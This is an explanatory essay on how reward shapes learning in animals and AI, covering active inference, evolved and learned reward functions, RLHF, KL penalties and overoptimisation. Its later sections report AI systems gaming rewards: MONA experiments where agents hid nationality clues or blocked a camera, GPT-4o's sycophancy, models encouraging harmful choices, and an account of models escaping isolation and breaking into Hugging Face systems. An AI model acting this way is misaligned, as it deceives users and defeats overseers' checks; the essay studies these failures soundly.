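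If concepts can change faster than habits, that could explain why people sometimes change their values after a single conversation or book, which is too fast for a habit that grows by repetition. It could also explain why they act against values they sincerely hold. A new vegetarian may change her idea of meat within a week and still reach for the ham sandwich out of habit.

The hypothesis is speculative, and none of the experiments above tests it. Researchers could test it by describing an unfamiliar food to people alongside foods they like, without letting them taste it, and measuring whether they would then pay more for it. Concepts also couldn't replace reward. A child can learn what generosity is from other people's speech, but that doesn't make her want to be generous. Something has to attach value to the concept, and the obvious candidates are praise and approval, which are themselves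 rewards. Bodily needs probably limit the influence of concepts too. Someone who hasn't eaten for two days cares less about having a proper lunch than someone choosing between two meals does.

### Preferences written as expectations

The word "prior" is most literal in active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. An agent has a model that assigns probabilities to its observations, and it acts to bring about the probable ones. To give the agent a preference, the modeller assigns a high probability to whatever the agent is supposed to want. An agent that prefers a body temperature of 37°C "expects" to observe 37°C, and warms itself when it observes 35°C.

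Let $\tilde p(o)$ be the probability that represents the agent's preference for observation $o$. In a common version of the theory, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

$$G = -E[\ln \tilde p(o)] - I$$

The average is over the observations the plan is likely to bring, and $I$ is the information the agent expects to gain about the state of the world. If we set $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)/\lambda}$, then $\ln \tilde p(o)$ is $r(o)/\lambda$ minus a constant. An agent that lowers $G$ then collects ordinary reward plus an information reward.

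If 37°C has a probability of 0.9 and 35°C has 0.1, the higher temperature is worth $\ln 9$, or 2.2, more than the lower one. This equals the soup's head start in the canteen, but there the probabilities described what the student usually does, whereas here they describe what the agent wants. In practice the modeller still decides how much information is worth relative to warmth by choosing λ, even though the theory puts both terms in the same units. Halving λ doubles the importance of warmth and leaves that of information unchanged.

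But people expect many things they don't want. Someone with chronic pain expects to be in pain tomorrow. If her preferences were ordinary expectations, each painful day would make pain more probable in her model, and she would gradually start to seek it out.

Defenders of the theory can answer that the agent has two sets of probabilities. One is a forecast, which changes with the evidence. The other represents preferences and doesn't have to follow the forecast. The patient forecasts pain, but pain still has a low probability in the set that represents her preferences. This answers the objection, but the second set now serves as a reward function, and calling it a belief adds little.

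A more ambitious answer is based on evolution. Animals that survive spend most of their time in conditions that suit them, so what is typical for a species is usually also good for it. A fish "expects" to be in water because its ancestors lived there. This explanation is plausible for temperature or hydration, but less so for things people want partly because they are rare, such as winning a prize.

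Critics have also asked why an agent that avoids surprise wouldn't stay in a dark, silent room. The usual reply is that an animal that expects food and light would find such a room very surprising. That is true, but those expectations are again preferences, and evolution, learning or a modeller still has to supply them.

Piray and Daw point to another way of treating choice as inference. The default policy is the prior, reward serves as the evidence, and the final choice combines the two as in Bayes' rule. With λ at 1, the student's prior odds favour soup by 9 to 1 and reward favours curry by 7.4 to 1, so the combined odds are about 1.2 to 1 for soup, or 55%. This avoids the objection because the prior describes what she usually does, and therefore what is likely, while what she wants is represented by the reward.

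### Is a learned prior a reward?

If reward is the signal that a learner is built to get more of, most learned priors are not rewards. Learned concepts are part of value because they affect the prediction of reward. Active inference refers to rewards as preferences, and the theory doesn't require the agent to have learned them. The yoghurt may have changed the value people attached to food or the way their bodies turned food into reward, and we can't tell which from ratings alone.

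The default policy is less clear-cut, because its penalty has the same units as reward. Piray and Daw use the penalty to explain why people find it effortful to override a practised response. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They tend to read the word instead, but make fewer mistakes when correct answers earn money. These errors could come from a bias at the moment of choice, which wouldn't be a reward. If the penalty really reduces the learner's reward, though, she should also try to avoid situations that call for unusual actions.

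Suppose the student can eat in either of two canteens. Each serves one dish worth 2 and one worth 0, and λ is 1. By default, she takes the better dish with probability 0.9 in the first canteen and 0.1 in the second. Her best possible scores are 1.91 and 0.49, so if she counts the penalty as a loss, she should pay up to 1.42 to eat in the first canteen. If her default is only a bias and she knows about it, she should pay only up to about 1.07, because she would get the better dish 99% of the time in the first canteen and 45% of the time in the second. The difference of 0.35 is the extra penalty for departing from her default in the second canteen, and an experiment that measured what people will pay could look for it.

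## Simulations of how evolution could write a reward function

Most learned priors depend on rewards the learner already has, and these ultimately come from an evolved reward function. Researchers can't observe natural selection producing such a function, but they can simulate the process by trying many reward functions and keeping those whose agents do well.

### A search outside the learner

In 2010, Singh and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem with two separate scores: the reward that the agent learns from, and fitness, a number for how well its whole life went. In nature that would be reproductive success, and in a simulation it is whatever the researchers decide to count, such as meals eaten. The best reward function is the one whose owner achieves the highest average fitness:

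$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} E\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $h$ is the history of one lifetime spent learning from reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime, averaged over many environments. This outer search can capture what all the environments have in common, for instance that food is worth having. The agent has to learn the rest, such as where the food is, within its own lifetime.

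One candidate reward function is fitness itself, for example one point per meal. The winning reward function can't do worse than this candidate, because the search could have chosen it instead. In one of the simulations, the winner does much better.

### A bird that can't see the worm

A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, which form three dead-end corridors joined at one end. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only when they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

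The bird builds a model of this world by counting what has followed each action in each situation. At every step, it takes the action that the model predicts will bring the highest discounted reward. But the model uses only the bird's current observation, so the bird can't take into account that it has just found a corridor empty.

Each candidate reward function has two terms:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

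$\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing what it hasn't done lately. This term is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The search was for the best pair of weights, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$.

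| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken lately | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that earned reward only for eating did far worse than a bird that acted at random. If it finds its first worm in the top corridor, its model predicts that the corridor sometimes contains a worm, so the bird goes back. But the next worm is somewhere else, and none will appear in the top corridor until the bird has eaten that one. After $n$ visits and one worm, the model's estimate of the chance of finding another there is $1/n$. This never reaches zero, and no other place looks better to a bird that has never found food elsewhere. The bird can therefore spend the rest of its life checking an empty corridor, which fits the average of about one worm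 eaten.

Under the best reward function, the bird gets a reward of about 0.89 for an action it hasn't taken for ten steps, six times as much as for a meal. This reward drives it out of the empty corridor and into the others. It still needs some reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat only by accident.

The winning bird needed about 24 steps per worm. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would need only about nine, and could eat more than 1,100 worms in a lifetime, so the extra reward makes up for only part of the missing memory. Singh and colleagues chose the second term because they expected it to help, and the search only set its weight. The result therefore shows that selection would favour a reward of this kind if one were available, but not that selection would produce one.

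### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

The bird needs a reward for exploring because it plans badly. If its model were correct and included a memory of the corridors, a reward for eating would be enough. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels, who concluded that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by maximising only its number of descendants. Rewards for intermediate steps, such as eating and sex, are useful to agents that lack this understanding.

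A short life is another limitation. In a second world, two boxes contain food, and an agent that opens one has a single step to eat before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 when it had just eaten and −0.05 for most of the time it was hungry, but only −0.01 as a box opened. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and knew how to get from one to the other when food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

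Reward shaping can't have the same effect, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and under the bird's faulty model the best policy is to keep checking the empty corridor. The reward has to make a lasting change to the bird's goal.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. The same search produced the reward for eating and the reward for opening empty boxes, both because they raise fitness. Sex leads to offspring more directly than childhood play does, but neither is itself reproductive success. On this view, we call a reward intrinsic when its connection to fitness is distant. This argument is about where rewards come from, so they can still differ in how they work. For example, food can lose its appeal over a meal in a way that a good book doesn't.

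### Learning a reward function by gradient

Trying out candidates one by one becomes impractical when a reward function has thousands of adjustable numbers. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward function and trained it by gradient. A small change in the network changes how the agent updates its policy, and the new policy changes how many points the agent earns in its task. The chain rule connects the two effects:

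$$\frac{dG}{d\eta} = \frac{dG}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}$$

$G$ is the total number of points over a lifetime, $\theta$ is the settings of the agent's policy, and $\eta$ is the settings of the reward network. In practice, the researchers traced this effect through only a limited number of updates and estimated the rest. Every lifetime began with a random policy, so only the reward network carried over from one life to the next. The agent learned only from the network's output, but the network received the history of the agent's whole life, including the points.

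In one task, the agent looked for a hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there every time. Two hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept drawing the agent away even after it had found the goal.

In another task, the agent could collect one of three objects in each episode. For each lifetime, the researchers drew object A's value from between −1 and 1, B's from between −0.5 and 0, and C's from between 0 and 0.5. C has the highest average value, at 0.25, but an agent that tries both A and C and sticks with the better one then averages about 0.40 per episode. The learned reward led agents to do almost exactly that, and to avoid B. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned directly from the points never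 opened a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy.

The network also learned to anticipate change. In one task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for choosing its current favourite. This made the agent's behaviour less predictable and helped it adapt.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the agent by reversing its controls, so that left became right and up became down, giving it extra diagonal moves, or replacing its learning algorithm. The reward network still helped in every case. A rival method that passed on a trained policy instead of a reward did better under the original conditions but performed poorly with the reversed controls. The learned reward depends on where the agent ends up rather than on which action it took to get there, so it still applies when the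 agent's actions change. However, all of these tasks were small grid worlds, and the new agents were tested on the same kinds of task as the old ones.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a reward and tested the result on a new task. The 120 candidates were homeostatic rewards with four needs: to see new views, pick things up, drop them and operate doors. The algorithm tried them on two training tasks, and Metoyer used the winner to train agents on a third. Averaged over training, these agents succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 0.4% for agents with only the task reward and 6% for agents with a novelty bonus. But only 4 of 20 runs learned the task reliably. With a reward that Metoyer had tailored to this task by hand, all 20 runs did, and the average success rate was 77%.

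A random search through another 120 candidates produced a reward that did about as well on the training tasks but worse on the new one. Each search produced only one winner, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

### Other answers to where reward comes from

These simulations pick whichever reward function scores highest. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution keeps whatever is good enough to survive, not only the fittest, and that some changes spread by chance. An evolved reward function may therefore be far from optimal. This weakens the simulations as a model of evolution, but Singh and colleagues' main conclusion requires only that some reward functions give their owners an advantage.

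Juechems and Summerfield start from set points rather than fitness. The body's set points come from evolution, and people learn others for things like financial security, health and moral worth. Reward is then progress towards a set point, which the brain can calculate for itself. This explains why people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing is the only apparent reward. It also fits their habit of finishing projects they know will lose money. But as Hamidi and Deacon point out, theories of this kind rely on evolution to explain the set points. Evolution may be enough to explain the set point for body temperature, but it can't have chosen the right bank balance. Someone who learns a new set point needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one, and if she uses another reward to do so, that reward also needs an explanation.

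Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that such a chain has to end somewhere. Suppose a student has one reward function for food and another for finding things out. Something has to determine which one applies at lunchtime. If that is a third reward function, something has to determine when it applies, and so on. Their single permanent objective, keeping future actions and situations varied, would stop this regress, but so would any other fixed rule for settling conflicts. Homeostatic reward already has such a rule, since the drive formula combines all the needs into one number. The regress is therefore a good argument for having some final rule, but not for choosing variety over any other.

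In *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), agents choose their own goals. Gershman proposes that an agent should pick the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of the reward prediction errors it will meet on the way. If the agent's predictions stay fixed while it pursues the goal, nearly everything in this sum cancels:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\right] = V - \hat V$$

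$V$ is the discounted reward the agent will actually collect, and $\hat V$ is what it predicted at the start. Suppose walking to the canteen is worth 9 to a student and she predicts 9. Learning to juggle would be worth 6, but she predicts only 2. Flying by flapping her arms is worth 0, and she predicts 0. The differences $V - \hat V$ are 0, 4 and 0, so she should learn to juggle. Once she can, her prediction will rise to 6, the difference will fall to 0, and she will look for something else to do.

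The best argument for this account is that people adopt goals that serve no obvious purpose and then pursue them efficiently. Gershman cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds had to get a pencil from a wall. Most of the children simply asked to fetch one took a pencil within easy reach, while those invited to play tended to choose one they had to jump for. Gershman also explains that an agent that chooses its own rewards wouldn't just assign a high reward to every outcome, because it would soon predict the high reward and the prediction error would fall to zero.

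It is less clear how an agent could use this rule. To choose juggling, the student has to know she will enjoy it more than she predicts, but if she knew that, she could correct the prediction. The agent would need a second, better forecast to use for choosing goals but not for predicting reward. Gershman acknowledges the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. The account also doesn't explain why an agent should want positive surprises. Evolution or a designer would have to build in that desire.

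### What a designer still has to specify

An outer search can save a designer a lot of guesswork. It is easy to count worms, but few people would have guessed that a meal should get about a seventh as much weight as doing something new. A fitness measure also only has to make sense over a whole life, while a reward has to guide the agent at every step.

But the designer still has to choose the fitness measure, which means deciding what she wants. In natural selection, animals survive and reproduce, or fail to, without anyone defining success. An engineer who searches for a good reward for a dishwashing robot has to decide how many broken glasses a faster wash is worth, just as she would if she wrote the reward herself.

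She also has to choose the environments for the search. Metoyer retrained agents with the winning reward on one of its original tasks and, as in the earlier wireheading experiments, added an action that reset all their needs. Their average success during training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% for agents that had only the task reward. The search had never included this action, so it could not reject rewards that were vulnerable to it. Animals that drink sucralose are in a similar position, because it was not available to their ancestors.

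Recent systems have made the search much more powerful by having language models write candidate reward functions as computer code, train a simulated robot on each one and revise the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that they can also exploit flaws in the fitness measure. In two tasks, a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the only raters, two of the researchers, judged all 9 to be unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

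Some of these systems replace the benchmark score with a model that evaluates videos of the robot. This avoids the need to write a formula, but a video may not show how hard the robot is pressing. Even the human raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated only weakly with the benchmark for the humanoid (0.26), compared with 0.78 for simpler tasks with a robot arm. Someone therefore has to check the evaluations as well as the reward.

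*Habitats* (2026) describes an attempt to do without a single hand-written target by evolving a population of reward functions, each paired with a policy that learns from it. A pair survives if its policy scores highest under its own reward and does better than random behaviour. This rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn from, but it doesn't favour behaviour that people find useful. A designer who wanted clean dishes would still need a standard for choosing among the survivors.

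## Language models: a learned prior first, rewards afterwards

An animal starts life with an evolved reward function, which shapes the habits, beliefs and tastes it acquires. Developers build a language model in the opposite order. They first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and apply rewards only afterwards. The initial training gives the model a broad learned prior, a probability for every possible continuation of a prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps for the models in ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model respond to prompts, rates the responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

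Language models learn the prior first because a model with random parameters would almost never write a sentence worth preferring to another, so rewards would give it almost nothing to learn from.

### A reward learned from ratings

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a rater will choose. If it gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual assumption is that

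$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%. If the rater chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning, whereas a water deficit of zero means that an animal has had enough water.

Raters often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. They add that most projects recruit raters from only one or two parts of the world. The reward model therefore learns a blend of conflicting judgements from a narrow group of people. It also makes its own mistakes, and a language model trained to maximise its scores will tend to produce text that it scores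 too highly.

### Paying to leave the starting model

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The starting model has usually already learned from ideal responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty builds up token by token. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.5, the penalty for choosing it is β × ln 5, or about 1.6β.

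Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward model. Someone who asked for a story idea ten times would get the same idea each time. The penalty also helps because reward models are fallible. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it keeps the language model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

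The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, which is the rule that described the student's default for soup. Like Piray and Daw, Korbak and colleagues read this rule as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the best policy, $\pi^*$, as the posterior. They show that the objective is equivalent to

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

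where $Z$ is the constant that makes the posterior's probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies match. Maximising reward minus the penalty is therefore the same task as approximating the posterior.

An example with invented numbers shows how the prior can suppress a mistake in the reward model. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a thorough answer 30% of the time and a meaningless string once in a million responses. The reward model gives the plain answer a score of 1, the thorough answer 2 and, by mistake, the meaningless string 8.

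| Penalty weight β | Plain answer | Thorough answer | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 41% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| 0.25 | Almost 0% | 0.001% | 99.999% |

When β falls from 1 to 0.25, the string goes from very rare to almost certain. A real model might not reach that point, because it would have to produce the string during training before the reward could reinforce it.

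The Bayesian reading separates two kinds of failure. The posterior may describe behaviour that nobody wants, as in the last row, or training may fail to reach the posterior. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, because maximising reward without a penalty ruins a model, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. As in active inference, someone still has to choose what to reward and how strongly, and they acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents that researchers can't retrain.

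### How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against a flawed reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices between pairs of responses. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the large reward model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

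In the simplest version, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the best. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The large model's score then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, so going twice as far as the peak wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

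They also tested the penalty and found that, at any given distance from the starting model, the large model's score was the same with or without it. The penalty limited reward hacking only by limiting how far the model moved, so the score levelled off sooner, much as it would if training stopped early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a newer formula that also includes the amount of preference data. The formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, which used a much larger model as the judge. But both studies used a model in place of people, so their results show how a small reward model fails to copy a large one. Ratings may fail to capture what people want in a different way.

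### Reasoning models without the penalty

Many developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning. When a problem has a known answer, they can often replace the reward model with a rule. *DAPO* (2025), a published training recipe, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. It drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from it anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) adds that a rule, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less reliable when the responses change, and that dropping the penalty saves memory.

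*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such recipes, lists several that drop the penalty and perform well, but also two that keep it and report large improvements. In one comparison, the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that it stopped improving on a mathematics competition. But *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. The best choice therefore seems to depend on the task and the starting model.

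As a compromise, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends keeping the penalty but periodically replacing the starting model with a recent copy of the trained one. The formula above shows that this weakens the penalty. After one stage of training, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the new starting model, the best policy after the next stage is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{2r/\beta}$. Four stages with β = 1 therefore have the same result as one stage with β = 0.25, and in the table they would make the meaningless string almost certain. Real training doesn't reach the optimum at every stage, as this calculation assumes it does, but the result suggests that a moving reference limits how fast a model changes without limiting how far it can get from the original starting model.

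*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference, and discounts the reward for each reasoning token. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer would receive 90% of the full reward after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 37% after 10,000.

These recipes are from 2025 and don't show how companies train their largest models today. Models can also still hack rule-based rewards. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning blank and gave only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the formatting markers around the missing reasoning.

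### Fast feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and they usually reflect how an answer seems at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

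A weighted sum with invented scores shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering one does, by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer scores higher whenever user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

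OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them measured the same thing as the new reward. Its small trial relied on users' thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

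This is good evidence that a company can overlook a longer-term aim when fast feedback looks positive. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, did not publish a comparison with and without the user ratings, and called its explanation an early assessment.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested short-sighted feedback under more controlled conditions in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on feedback from simulated users. Half of these users gave higher ratings to advice that pleased them in the short term but harmed them later. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained model encouraged her to do it. It offered a more cautious user healthier ways to manage stress.

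More capable models are not reliably safer under this kind of training. Larger models were less likely to exploit vulnerable users when they played a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more likely to do so when they gave general advice (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model's prior offers some protection against a bad reward when the model learns only from its own responses. If the model almost never writes a harmful answer, the reward can rarely reinforce one. Training on responses from other sources bypasses this protection. A prior can thus influence what a model learns even without a penalty for moving away from it.

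### Ratings after the consequences

A mouse can learn the value of a flavour from the drink's later effects on its body. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly trains language models on ratings collected after the rater has seen the consequences of an answer. It simulates those consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

Their main test used a shopping assistant. A simulated customer asked about three products, decided whether to buy one, and then rated the assistant. The researchers also measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

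When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction but worsened their results. One model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. When customers rated the assistant after learning whether their purchase met their needs, both satisfaction and results improved.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models with 200 people, who also shopped for fictional products:

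| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical for the two models, so a company that collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second. However, the outcome was easy to simulate because it mostly depended on whether a product had a certain feature. The effects of advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear and have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need more elaborate simulations.

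### Optimising one step with long-run approval

Another method leaves the long-term judgement to an overseer, who predicts whether an action will be useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus this approval:

$$r^{\text{MONA}}_t = r^{\text{immediate}}_t + r^{\text{approval}}_t$$

The agent's discount factor is effectively zero, so later rewards don't influence the current action. This removes the incentive to take an early step just to make cheating easier later, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise the cheating. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step seems useful to the overseer.

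Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third was a simple grid world.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Wrote correct but overly simple tests, then poor code that passed | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones |
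| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid clues to nationality in the summary | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change.

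In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training, which would be another case of a prior determining what an agent tries.

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once beat a champion with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also needs the overseer's predictions to be good enough. In the grid world, adding noise to the predictions made the agent need a longer horizon to solve the task, but longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems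 of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. Rating answers after their consequences are known might help, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring back cheating that takes several steps. In another version of the loan task, they based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence this copy through the tone of the summary, and its decisions depended on nationality again.

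The two sets of results are compatible, because showing consequences to a rater helps only if the consequences measure what the designer wants. In the shopping task, the outcome was a better guide to the customer's interests than a first impression, but in the loan task it favoured using the forbidden information.

### What rewards teach beyond the task

Reward hacking on one kind of task can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, these models then behaved worse on safety evaluations and in realistic tasks as agents. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as did "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions permit the exploit so that the model doesn't learn to see it as disobedience.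 Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the result is hard to reproduce because the study used closed models and gave limited details of their training.

A later incident at OpenAI suggests the problem also matters outside experiments. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, several of the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to find the answers to evaluation tasks as a main cause.

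OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model most responsible. Complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common during the run, and training had reinforced them. The company says this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. It also points to other patterns, including persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and communication between agents that were supposed to work alone. It is hard to tell how much each pattern mattered without a comparison model whose training did not reinforce the cheating.

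Many agents kept working after they had found the correct answer, acting on a guess about how they would be scored. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the extra work didn't raise their scores.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A language model has no body whose condition could change what an answer is worth. A drink becomes less rewarding as thirst is quenched, but a correct proof usually earns the same reward after a thousand proofs as after one. A model also has no need that builds up between conversations, as hunger does between meals. People can tire of eating the same lunch every day, but the ordinary training objective contains nothing like satiety, which may be one reason why language models need a penalty to keep their answers varied.

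People also receive rewards for as long as they live. A language model usually receives them only during training, so a thumbs-up in ChatGPT doesn't change the model that gave the answer. OpenAI may use the rating to train a later version, so the feedback is slow even when the user reacts at once. After training, the rewards remain only as a new set of default behaviours. A mouse that learns to like the wrong flavour can correct the mistake over its next few drinks, but the sycophantic GPT-4o could not learn from its users' later regrets, and OpenAI had to replace it.

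## Proposals to build human-like reward into advanced AI

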